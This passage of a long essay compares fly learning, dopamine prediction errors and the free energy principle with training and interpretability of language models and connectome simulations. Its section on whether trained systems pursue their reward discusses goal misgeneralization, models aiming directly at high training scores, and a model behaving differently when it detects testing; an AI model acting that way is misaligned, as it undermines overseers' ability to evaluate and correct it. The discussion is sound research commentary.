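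3. The predictions travel to reflex circuits, mainly in the spinal cord, which contract the muscles in whatever way cancels the difference between predicted and actual sensations.
4. The hand arrives at the cup. The hypothesis is now true and the error is gone.

This account has no motor commands and no goals separate from the prediction. Clark adds that it also replaces the penalties in ordinary theories of movement with expectations, so a penalty for jerky movement becomes an expectation of moving smoothly. He also quotes Friston's admission that this does not make the calculation any easier.

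The second step is the weak one. Hohwy asks why the brain should expect future sensations to be more precise than present ones, and suggests that it has a general expectation that the world changes, so any hypothesis becomes outdated. That might explain why people move at all, but not why someone reaches for the cup rather than the lamp.

Defenders can now say that the motionless fly's model gives a low probability to being injured, so each shock is surprising however well the smell predicts it. But this means the fly is certain the shock is coming and also finds it improbable. Formal models deal with this by using two sets of probabilities. One is the agent's forecast of what will happen under each plan. The other, its *prior preferences*, gives high probability to the states it is supposed to be in. The agent picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which includes *risk*,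 a measure of how far the forecast departs from the preferences.

Suppose the fly's preferences give shock a probability of 0.01. Staying makes shock certain, so the risk is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. Leaving makes safety certain, so the risk is ln(1/0.99) = 0.01, and the fly leaves. If its preferences gave shock a probability of 0.99, the same fly with the same accurate forecasts would stay. The preferences replace the earlier separate rule about good and bad outcomes, and 4.6 could equally be read as a measure of how bad a shock is.

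The technical literature largely supports this. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) shows that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the modeller gives the agent preferences. Without them, the agent only ends up with an accurate model of its surroundings. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that researchers use the same symbol for forecasts and preferences, although the two usually differ, and have not agreed on a basic definition of expected free energy. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), expected free energy is also not an upper bound on surprise. So the rule that saves the fly doesn't simply follow from the instruction to keep surprise low.

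### Hohwy and Clark

Hohwy and Clark both defend predictive processing, but disagree about how much it explains and where the mind ends. In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy argues that minimising prediction error is the only principle of brain activity. He thinks the free energy principle must be true of the whole mind or of none of it, much as biologists would doubt evolution altogether if it could not explain spiders' eyes. He also concludes that the mind lies inside the skull and spinal cord, cut off from the world, because the brain can only compare its own predictions with its own input.

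In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), Clark accepts that the brain makes predictions but rejects the idea that the mind is sealed off. He argues that the mind's boundary can shift, and can take in the body and things outside it. One of his examples is an experiment in which Botox injections that stiffened people's faces also slowed their reading of emotional sentences, which suggests that the face takes part in understanding them.

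He also distinguishes minimising free energy in the broad sense from doing so by prediction. A single-celled organism that swims towards food by following a chemical gradient minimises free energy in the broad sense because it keeps itself in states it can survive, but it may do this with fixed responses and no predictions. By that standard, any fly that stays alive minimises free energy, even one with only reflexes. The hypothesis about the path from the senses to behaviour depends on the narrower claim that the fly's nervous system generates predictions of its input and acts to cancel the errors.

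The need for speed is a reason to doubt that the narrower claim holds in general. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, argues that correcting errors takes repeated rounds of testing, which an animal facing a lion does not have time for. He quotes Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". Friston relies on their theorem about regulators. A fly that jumps away from a looming shape is also short of time. A defender could answer that the inherited jump is itself a prediction, but it is one only in the broad sense.

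### The dark room

One objection to the idea that living things avoid surprise is that they should then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark debated this objection in 2012. Friston replied that surprise depends on the animal's model of the world. Sensory input in a dark room varies little, so its average surprise taken alone is low, but it is very surprising relative to the model of an animal that expects light and activity. Animals that evolved to live in caves do stay in the dark.

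The expectations that matter most concern the body. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) suggests, for example, that natural selection could have built in an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration as a prior belief. An animal with such beliefs would leave the room to eat.

Sun and Firestone object in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote Klein's earlier description of the forecast, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". This is the human equivalent of the motionless fly. If a thirsty person wrongly predicts that they will drink, revising the prediction removes the error, just as finding water would. Making the prediction impossible to revise doesn't help much, because people do forgo water when they are fasting or know that it is unsafe.

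*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) replies that animals are optimists. Their models keep predicting healthy blood sugar during a famine, and this prediction has a high inborn precision, so the error persists until they find food. In this view, hunger strikers have temporarily given higher precision to a social expectation. The paper holds that there is no essential difference between a goal and a prediction.

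In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply that a prediction is optimistic only if the agent wants it to come true. An optimistic hermit predicts a day alone, while another optimist may predict a feast with friends. Sun and Firestone also describe a person who predicts drinking too much on a night out and asks friends to prevent it. If confident predictions fulfil themselves, this prediction should lead to more drinking.

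Hohwy discusses a similar case, in which someone asks for a date while expecting a refusal. He suggests that a confident long-term expectation of finding a partner drives the attempt. The drinker might likewise have a long-term expectation of staying healthy, but an observer could infer that expectation only from what the drinker wants.

Another defence relies on curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent minimising free energy over a long period should leave the dark room to learn about the world, because this will improve its later predictions. The mathematics does contain a term that favours informative actions. But curiosity cannot explain why the fly escapes the shocks in the tube. A fly that already predicts every shock has nothing more to learn there, but neither does a fly that predicts every drop of sugar, so curiosity would drive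 both out equally. Designers of artificial agents also have to choose how much curiosity to include. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), an agent that preferred what it could already predict would settle in a dark room, and the designers avoid this by adjusting a parameter that scales its preferences.

Much of the debate concerns poetry, rollercoasters and hunger strikes, and evidence from flies has little bearing on these. The reply that animals evolved to expect certain states is much more convincing for a fly, since selection could plausibly have fixed a short list of bodily states that a fly must stay in. But that list does the same job as the inherited evaluators for sugar, bitterness and shock. The rejoinder therefore seems partly right, because the theory still contains goals, expressed as probabilities.

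### Can anyone test it?

Van de Cruys and colleagues say their account is highly testable because, once a researcher specifies an animal's body, surroundings and initial expectations, all its behaviour must follow from the attempt to minimise long-term error. Seth and colleagues, defending the same theory in the same exchange, say the free energy principle is a framework and not a testable hypothesis. Both can be right if the principle is untestable by itself but the models built with it are testable.

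The difficulty is that a system's initial expectations determine which actions minimise its surprise. In the 2012 debate, Thornton imagined four camera robots that each see a pink blob while filming a football match. One does nothing, because its model treats blobs as normal. Another wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third recognises a pink elephant and flees. All four minimise surprise. When Clark asked whether the principle of minimising surprise was a tautology, Friston answered "Yes and no". He compared it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't by itself give the path of any planet.

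Hohwy sensibly proposes accepting an expectation as an explanation only if there is independent evidence for it. For example, experiments have shown that people expect light to come from above, so researchers can use that expectation to explain other illusions. The equivalent for flies would be to estimate a fly's preferences about sugar and shock in one task and use them to predict its choices in another. But an ordinary model that chooses the best predicted outcome could also pass this test, using the same numbers as values rather than expectations. The two theories differ more clearly in mechanism, because only the prediction-error theory replaces motor commands with sensory predictions.

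### Do flies predict their own sensory input?

The *optomotor reflex* helps a flying fly keep its course. When the whole scene slides to the left, the fly turns left until the sliding stops. This looks rather like action that cancels a sensory prediction error, with a motionless scene as the prediction, although a thermostat works in much the same way. But when a fly chooses to turn right, the scene slides left, and the reflex should turn the fly back.

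*A History of Corollary Discharge* describes a solution that Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950. A copy of the motor command, the *efference copy*, goes to the visual system, which subtracts the motion that the turn should cause. They tested this by rotating a fly's head 180 degrees, which reversed the motion it saw. Once the fly started to turn in either direction, it circled continuously.

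Suppose a right turn normally makes the scene slide left by 10 units. The fly expects this slide and subtracts it, which leaves nothing to react to. With its head upside down, the fly sees a slide of 10 to the right while expecting 10 to the left, so it reacts to a slide of 20 to the right and turns further right. If flies switched off the reflex during their own turns, the reversal should have made no difference. If they left the reflex on and subtracted nothing, normal flies would find it hard to turn.

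Researchers have since recorded such a signal in *Drosophila*. Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon found in 2015 that one identified visual neuron involved in the reflex receives a silencing input linked to the motor system during rapid flight turns. Kim, Fenk and colleagues reported at the *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2016) that all nine such cells they recorded, three in the horizontal system (HS) and six in the vertical system, received input of this kind.

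Later work suggests that flies do not always subtract a prediction. Fischer and Schnell (2022), in *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, studied turns triggered by a looming shape. In spontaneous turns, the efference copy has the right sign to cancel the visual motion that the fly causes. In the escape turns, an inhibitory signal suppressed excitatory responses in only some of the HS cells, whichever way the fly turned. Left and right turns move the scene in opposite directions, so a prediction of that motion should change sign. Suppression in both directions looks more like weakening a reflex that would interfere with the escape.

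These experiments are good evidence that flies take account of the sensory effects of their own movements, but weaker evidence that their movements come from sensory predictions. Clark argues that a predictive brain has no motor command to copy, because the signal sent to the muscles is already a prediction of what the movement will feel like. He thinks most of the evidence for efference copies only shows that brains predict the sensory results of movement, which is also part of his theory. The fly recordings are compatible with either view, since the input to a visual neuron could have the same effect whether it began as a command or as a prediction.

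The circling fly is hard to explain under a strong version of the theory. It kept turning without correcting its visual prediction, which was wrong the whole time. Perhaps flies can adjust, but slowly. An experimenter could test this by tethering a fly and making the scene slide twice as far as usual whenever it turns. If the fly learns to reduce its sensory errors, the cancelling signal should gradually grow to match, whereas a fixed copy of the command would stay the same size.

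### Why dopamine errors do not settle the matter

The dopamine evidence from flies, monkeys and mice mostly concerns reinforcement prediction errors, which can be good or bad, whereas sensory prediction errors are neither. Unexpected sugar and unexpected shock both depart from the predicted input, so a fly that aimed only to reduce such departures should avoid both.

The theory can accommodate the recorded bursts and dips by redescribing reward as a reduction in prediction error. On this account, a hungry fly expects to be well fed, so eating sugar removes an error, and unexpected sugar removes it faster than expected. Van de Cruys and colleagues give a special role to doing better than expected at reducing error, and Seth and colleagues mention models that treat rewards as prior expectations and make detailed predictions about reinforcement learning. But the redescription shows only that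 the theory is compatible with the recordings, since temporal-difference learning with a separate rule for choosing actions accounts for the same bursts and dips.

Klein counts reward prediction errors among the particular cases where error signals work well. Sending a single number around the brain takes few resources, and learning to judge a result is often easier than working out the right answer directly. Other tasks may need other solutions.

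The milk experiment in rats comes closer to supporting the theory, because dopamine neurons responded to a sensory error when one kind of milk replaced another that the rats liked equally well. But this response is evidence about how rats learn, not why they act. A rat could learn from the surprise and then go back for more of the new milk.

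## How far do these findings carry over to artificial learning systems?

The equations in this debate have passed back and forth between animal research and engineering. Engineers were using the Widrow-Hoff rule in 1960, twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner published essentially the same equation to describe animal learning. Sutton and Barto drew on the psychologists' work when they developed temporal-difference learning, which neuroscientists then used to explain the monkey recordings.

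This history makes some similarities between brains and machines less impressive. A program that learns from a temporal-difference error has a signal like the one in monkey dopamine neurons because a programmer put it there. Similarities are more informative when nobody built them in, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a good place to look for such similarities.

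### Predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and gives a probability to each word that could come next. (Real models work with pieces of words, but whole words make the example simpler.) In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, developers run a vast amount of text through the model and adjust its *weights*, the strengths of its connections, to reduce

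loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the text so far is "The fly turned away from the", the next word is "smell", and the model considers only three words.

| Possible next word | Probability | Target | Error (target − probability) | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smell | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| light | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
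| sugar | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.23 |

The step lowers the loss from 1.61 to 0.78. The last column assumes that each probability's score rises or falls by the error. In real training, the weights change, which changes the scores.

Each error has the same form as R − V in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but there is one for every possible word. Pretraining is therefore a kind of supervised learning in which the text supplies the correct answers. The loss is also the same quantity as surprise in the free energy principle. An animal can reduce its surprise by moving somewhere else, but a model in pretraining can only improve its predictions, because it doesn't control which text comes next.

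The loss formula has no term for what is good or bad for the model. If the model gives "recovered" and "died" the same probability after "The patient", its loss is the same whichever word follows. It may learn a lot about illness and death, because people write about them, but it learns this the same way it learns spelling. The closest equivalent to this loss in an animal is a sensory prediction error.

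Language models have become very capable by predicting things that are mostly neutral. This is a reason to doubt that a capable brain must mainly predict good and bad outcomes, though it is not evidence about what brains do.

### Adding reward

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with rewards. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes a basic cycle in which the language model writes an answer, a *reward model* scores it, and a learning procedure uses the score to update the language model. For mathematics or programming, a program can often check the answer and give 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

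The update depends on how a reward compares with other rewards. According to *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the most common methods first normalise the rewards into values called *advantages*. Suppose a model answers the same problem four times and is right once, so its average reward is 0.25. In the simplest version, the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

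This is close to the rule that Rajagopalan and colleagues proposed for flies, in which the fly compares each reward with the average of recent rewards. If the model is right all four times or wrong all four times, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from that problem. PPO, another common method, is closer to the Rescorla-Wagner rule because it trains a second network to predict the reward and uses that prediction to calculate the advantage.

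Most of these methods treat time differently from temporal-difference learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that the reward usually comes only after the model finishes its response, so it makes sense to treat the whole response as a single choice, like pulling one lever of a slot machine. If a long proof goes wrong in the third line, the correct lines before the mistake usually get the same advantage as the mistake.

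Reward training adds a signal that some outcomes are better than others, which pretraining lacks. The reward model or checking program plays a role similar to a fly's inborn reactions to sugar and shock, but people chose what it should reward.

### Evolution, lifetime learning and training

| Process | What counts as success | What changes | What passes on | Is there a body to keep alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
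| Natural selection | Surviving offspring | Genes, over generations | Genes | Yes |
| Learning in a fly's lifetime | Sugar, shock and other events that the fly reacts to from birth | Connections between neurons | Nothing after death | Yes |
| Pretraining | A high probability for the real next word | Weights | All the weights | No |
| Reward training | High scores from people, other models or automatic checks | Weights | All the weights | No |
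| Learning within a conversation | Whatever the prompt asks for | The model's activity, but not its weights | Usually nothing | No |

People often compare pretraining with evolution and a conversation with an animal's lifetime. The comparison is reasonable in one way, since pretraining is long and general, while a conversation is short and depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. Meta reported that it pretrained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After pretraining, a model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt, just as a fly can learn from a single pairing of smell and shock.

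But a fly inherits genes that guide the growth of its brain, not its parents' memories. Reward training starts with every connection exactly as pretraining left it, so in this respect it is more like further learning by the same animal.

Learning within a conversation may also differ from what flies do. *Semantic Bandits* (2026), a paper on how models learn from rewards in a prompt, describes a 2022 argument by Min and colleagues that models adapt reasoning learned in pretraining to the examples they are given, rather than really learning from those examples. The paper also cites a finding that models learn more slowly from rewards when the options have no meaningful labels. Rats, too, bring expectations to a task. They readily connect sickness with a taste but not with a light, though their expectations presumably came from selection.

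The biggest difference is that a pretrained language model has no body to keep alive, so predicting the wrong word doesn't threaten its survival. The evolutionary argument for predicting good and bad outcomes therefore gives no reason to expect such a model to predict them. If it does represent them, the cause must be its training text, the developers' rewards or the demands of a task.

### Are brains and language models the same kind of predictor?

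In *Ourselves*, a chapter of Antikythera's online book *What Is Intelligence?*, the Google AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas writes that "Prediction underlies intelligence at every scale", from single bacteria to the cortex. In an earlier chapter, *Learning*, he compares how language models learn from text with a method for training image models that hides up to three quarters of a picture. The network learns to fill in the hidden part, which requires it to learn how objects look.

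Agüera y Arcas argues that people learn to see in a similar way. Our eyes jump to a new spot about five times a second, and each jump tests the brain's guess about something it had not seen clearly. He describes experiments in which a screen showed readable text only in a window about 18 characters wide that followed the reader's eyes. The rest of the screen showed random letters, but the whole page looked clear to the reader.

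The comparison helps explain how a system can learn without labels or rewards. But Agüera y Arcas says he uses "prediction" and "modelling" almost interchangeably, and he counts guesses about hidden parts of the present or past as predictions. A brain could be a predictor in that sense even if it never learned from a reinforcement prediction error, so his claim is broader than the hypothesis about flies and easier to satisfy.

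He also lists neuroscientists' objections to comparing brains with deep networks. Real neurons send spikes and are far more complicated than artificial ones. Nobody thinks the brain uses the standard training algorithm, backpropagation, in its usual form. Image networks may pass signals through a hundred layers, which would take too long with real neurons, and much of the cortex's wiring carries signals backwards. He replies that networks of simple units can in principle imitate complicated units, that researchers have found more biologically plausible versions of backpropagation, and that a small network with feedback can perform the same computation as a deep one by running for several steps.

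These replies are reasonable, but they only show that brains could work like deep networks. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) comes closer to testing whether they do. It compared brain activity in people beginning to learn a language with the internal activity of artificial networks. A network trained to predict the next word matched the brain data more widely than one trained to classify items as correct. A third, trained by rewards, showed no significant match even though it performed the task well.

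The researchers caution that this doesn't establish that prediction is necessary or sufficient for human learning. Two systems that learned a language by different rules can also have similar activity because the language itself is strongly structured.

### Error-like signals inside language models

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. In each round of a game, the model chose left or right to reach a state called Apple or Orange, which brought no reward, then chose left or right again and received a reward. The prompt contained the results of earlier rounds, and the model's weights never changed. The model often found the best pair of choices, while a version with 8 billion weights performed at roughly chance level.

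A temporal-difference learner, which values a state by the reward it leads to, matched the model's choices better than a learner that used only the immediate reward.

The researchers then trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, in the 34th of 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Its activity jumped when a reward was unexpected, or when a choice led to a different state than it had before.

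A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and this feature was the best match among many. Stronger evidence is that switching it off made the model play worse and less like a temporal-difference learner. Switching off the feature in the same layer that was least related to the error had no such effect. This experiment is similar to the fifth test for fly dopamine neurons, whether their activity affects what the fly learns.

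In another task, which had no reward, the model read a list of names produced by a random walk among 15 points in three clusters and predicted the next name. Some of its features correlated at up to 0.60 with the errors of a temporal-difference learner that predicted future points. The correlation with simple surprise at the next name was only 0.18. When the researchers switched off the best-matching feature, the model's accuracy dropped from 24.3% to 18.9%. So Llama's error-like signals are not specific to reward, a bit like the rat dopamine neurons that responded to a new flavour of milk.

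This is good evidence that training on text alone can produce something like temporal-difference learning. It isn't a wholly independent invention, because people wrote the text and some of it probably explained reinforcement learning. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model closely and do not know which circuits compute the error.

Behaviour gives weaker support. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) fitted a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the choices of a language model and of people. The rule had separate learning rates for outcomes better and worse than expected, and the rate for better outcomes was higher in both. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.2, and an option gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the prediction settles around 0.67, above the true average of 0.5. But a fitted rule only describes choices, and the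 language model could have copied this optimism from human text.

#### "Dopamine neurons" in a language model

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, called parts of a language model "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". By "neuron" they mean one of the numbers that make up the model's internal activity. They trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict from this activity whether the model would solve a problem, and found that less than 1% of the numbers were enough to make the prediction.

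In one experiment, the researchers set 1% of the numbers in a single layer to zero, choosing those that the probe relied on most. Averaged over four layers, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. It fell only to 74.6% when they chose the numbers at random. Zeroing the selected numbers in one layer hardly affected the model's results on two tests of factual knowledge. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected numbers may overlap with ones that are unusually large.

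To find the "dopamine neurons", they divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution many times from each break. If 20% of the attempts succeed from one break and 70% from the next, the paragraph between them has a prediction error of about +0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors. Using it to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

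The name "dopamine neurons" overstates the finding. The probe shows that the error can be estimated from the model's activity, but not that the model computes the error or learns from it. Dopamine changes connections in a fly's brain, but Xu and colleagues do not show that the model's signals change what it learns.

#### A good-bad direction

Other researchers have found signals in language models for how well things are going. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models in mazes where landing on one neutral symbol brought a reward and landing on another brought a punishment. The models' activity before choices that led to the rewarded symbol was nearly opposite to their activity before choices that led to the punished one.

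Adding the punishment pattern to a model's activity made it refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and describe itself more negatively. It had these effects even in models that had never seen the maze, so the researchers concluded that reward training uses a good-bad distinction that already exists. The results were similar when they replaced reward training with supervised training, so the effect is not specific to learning from rewards. The researchers do not claim that the models experience anything.

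*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern that depended heavily on what information the model already had. An unavoidable wind blew the model onto a square worth +15 or −15 points. Sometimes the model received an announcement three steps earlier of where it would land. The researchers found the direction in the model's activity that best separated good outcomes from bad ones, and called it a valence direction.

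The valence direction's signal looks more like a memory of the prediction than a reinforcement prediction error, which should show up only briefly, at the announcement. The direction began to separate good from bad at the announcement and continued to do so until the wind came. In the main model, Qwen3-4B, good and bad outcomes were also easier to tell apart after an announcement than without one, even when the model always learned its score afterwards. Swapping the announcement in the transcript for the opposite one reversed, on average, the direction's reading after the wind.

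If the direction tracks discounted future reward, the gap between good and bad should grow as the wind approaches. It did in three of the four models that had not been trained on the maze, but it shrank in the fourth.

Li and colleagues also showed why changing a model's activity does not establish what that activity normally does. Adding a natural amount of the valence direction changed 3.8% of Qwen3-4B's actions, while equally large random changes altered at most 1%. But removing the direction left the effect of the announcement almost intact. After the researchers trained the model in mazes with rewards, removing the direction at three layers reduced the announcement's effect by 19%, compared with 2% before training. This suggests that reward training makes a model rely more on value-like signals, though the researchers compared only one training run.

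Like the fly that stays in the tube, language models can evidently represent value without acting on it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo and Pan, 2026) found that language-model agents often contained useful information about an action's future results but did not reliably choose accordingly. A controller that read this information and adjusted the model's activity improved the agents' results.

### Networks built from the fly's wiring diagram

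Researchers have also tried to reproduce the fly's learning circuit on a computer, neuron by neuron. Several models from 2026 use a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses.

In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) simulated about 139,000 neurons of the adult fly brain. Only the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons could change, and Asis simulated punishment by making twelve dopamine neurons that signal punishment fire. After 30 pairings of a smell with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that smell dropped from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their response to another smell changed little. The trained network could then learn a second smell almost as well as an untrained network could, without forgetting the first.

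The learning rule does not use a prediction error. Dopamine weakens a connection in proportion to the Kenyon cell's activity, and the connection slowly recovers. Learning still levelled off by about the twentieth trial, which again shows that a plateau alone reveals little about the rule. To make the brain work, Asis also had to reverse the effect of 44 neurons that otherwise made every smell look the same, and multiply the strength of the connections into the Kenyon cells by eight. His controls switched off or scrambled the learning rule but left the wiring unchanged, so they do not show whether the real wiring matters.

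#### Does the real wiring help?

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, compared a fly's real wiring with an altered version. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord, without any training, and connected them to a simulated fly body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odor sources in nine arenas. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept the number of connections each neuron had, it reached 18%.

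The real wiring played a narrower role than these numbers suggest. The researchers wrote the rule that turns the fly towards or away from a smell, and the network supplied one number to that rule, the balance of activity between approach and avoidance neurons. In one arena, the rewired fly reached an average of 0.10 out of three sources. When the researchers fixed the balance at about the value the real wiring produced, the rewired fly reached an average of 2.55.

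In a learning test, the researchers paired the smell with a reinforcement signal that weakened the connections onto approach neurons. All 20 simulated flies reached the source before training, and none did afterwards. But the flies also avoided the smell if the signal came without it, because most Kenyon cells were firing all the time. The learning became specific to the pairing only after the researchers reduced the strength of one class of connections to 15%. They supplied the reinforcement signal themselves, so the network did not compute an error. They suggest letting the fly's own dopamine neurons produce the signal, with feedback from the output neurons, which would be a good way to test whether the real wiring computes a prediction error.

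*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) explains how comparisons like this can favour the real wiring by accident. A connectome doesn't record how excitable each neuron is, so researchers choose such values themselves, often adjusting them until the model with the real wiring works, and then use the same values for the shuffled wiring. The network of Minnick and colleagues has a mild version of this problem, because earlier researchers set the strength of its synapses using real fly wiring. The gap between 95% and 18% is large, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if the rewired network had settings chosen for it.

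Liu simulated a mushroom body that learned whether each of 60 smells was good or bad. Liu compared wirings using settings chosen for the real wiring, the best settings for each wiring, and the best settings that also agreed with other measurements.

| Feature of the real wiring | Settings chosen for the real wiring | Best settings for each wiring | Best settings that fit other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
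| Separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment | 22 points better | 40 points better | 22 points better |
| Connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons | 9 points better | 9 points better | 9 points worse |

The numbers are differences in how accurately the model remembered the smells, in percentage points. The second row compares the real wiring with a version that swapped the connections of different Kenyon cells. The reversal depended on the share of active Kenyon cells that belonged to one particular type. In imaging of real flies, this share is about 44%, and at around that level the model with the real wiring learned successfully with only one of 120 settings. Real flies learn, so the model must be missing something.

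The separation of reward and punishment signals is the best candidate for designers of artificial systems to borrow from the fly. The comparison doesn't extend to the prediction-error hypothesis, because none of the three studies tested whether a network works better with an error signal than without one.

### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

People also use evolution to predict what goals an artificial system will end up with. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made an influential version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019):

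1. Training searches for weights that do well on an objective that the developers chose.
2. The resulting system may itself search for actions that do well by some internal standard.
3. Training judges only what the system does on the training tasks. If a different internal standard leads to the same behaviour there, training cannot tell it from the intended one.
4. When the system meets new situations, the two standards may lead to different behaviour.

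Natural selection is the usual example. It favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and company. Those desires used to lead to children fairly reliably, but many people now satisfy them while using contraception. Flies that learn to approach a sweet sugar with no nutritional value are a smaller example.

Researchers have seen this happen in artificial systems too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which the reward was a coin at the far right of every level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward in training.

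This is unsurprising given how reward training works. The advantage determines how much more or less likely each response becomes, but the model doesn't need to represent the reward. Alexander Turner made this point in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Similarly, a trained fly approaches the smell and the sugar, but the learning rule doesn't require it to want dopamine. Andy Han discusses the maze experiment with neutral symbols in *How's it going?* (2026). He suspects that the trained models do not like the rewarded symbol outside the maze, though he has not studied this rigorously.

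This shows that a system trained on a reward need not pursue it, but some systems might. Our ancestors could not aim for reproductive fitness because they had no concept of it. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward training and can often predict how developers will score a task. A model that aims directly for a high score would do well in training, so training could strengthen that tendency.

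The strongest objection is that evolution is the wrong comparison. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Natural selection could influence human desires only indirectly, through genes that affect how a brain develops and what it finds rewarding. Training changes the weights that produce the behaviour, so developers have much more direct control. On this view, the right question is whether people come to want what their brains' reward systems reinforce, and to a large extent they do. This weakens the contraception example but doesn't remove the problem, because the program in the video game learned the wrong goal even though it was trained directly.

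Fitness only describes which genes become more common, whereas a training reward is a number that someone chose. Developers can also test a model in new situations and retrain it if it does something they don't want, while natural selection can change behavior only over many more generations. But developers may not think to test the situation that matters, and a model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

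Singh and colleagues found that simulated agents did better when their reward also took thirst into account. This is a better lesson from evolution than contraception is. Even an ideal designer might therefore give a limited learner goals that differ from the designer's own, and the learner may keep those goals after they stop being useful.

These cases are evidence that a system can perform well under selection or reward training without adopting the objective behind it. They cannot show how often this happens in language models, or which goals result. To find out, researchers would need experiments like the one with the coin, where they separate the reward from the things that usually come with it and see which the model pursues.

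## Is a prediction-error signal a sign of pleasure or pain?

A program that learns to run towards a coin may feel nothing when it gets there, and so may a fly that learns to approach a smell. Yet people often take a reward or punishment signal as evidence of feeling. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The animal or machine has a signal that tracks reinforcers, such as sugar and shock, and it learns from that signal.
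2. Reinforcers are the things that feel good or bad.
3. So the animal or machine feels something good or bad when the signal changes.

The premise about the signal is doubtful for flies, because only some of their dopamine neurons behave like error signals. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that reinforcers feel good or bad, and feeling is not part of the definition of a reinforcer.

### Learning without feeling

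One line of code is enough to run the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

V = V + 0.3 × (R − V)

If R is 1 a few times in a row and then 0, the error turns negative, but few people would call the program disappointed. Nothing in the line of code makes R good or bad, and a shopkeeper could use the same line to forecast tomorrow's milk sales. Adding a second line that picks whichever option has the higher V would make R a reinforcer, because R would then affect what the program does. Anyone who thinks that every reinforcer feels good or bad has to accept that this two-line program has feelings.

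*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes evidence that, even in brains, reinforcement does not always work through pleasure and pain. In the 1980s most researchers, including Robinson and Berridge, believed that dopamine caused the pleasure of rewards. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum never chose to eat or drink, but they still licked their lips normally when a sweet solution entered their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without increasing these signs of pleasure.

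Robinson and Berridge therefore separate *liking*, the pleasure of a reward, from *wanting*, the pull of a reward or its cue on behaviour. Wanting in this sense need not be a conscious desire. In one study they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported no effect from either and said both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

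Some evidence separates liking from dopamine less clearly. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, a paper on rats' licking, reports that some dopamine-blocking drugs shorten bursts of licking, just as watering down the sugar does, which looks like reduced pleasure. Lip-licking is also an imperfect measure of pleasure, since rats without most of their forebrain still swallow more sugar solution when hungry. If Berridge is right, though, dopamine could make a smell more attractive to an animal without making anything more pleasant.

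#### Spinal cords and sleeping people

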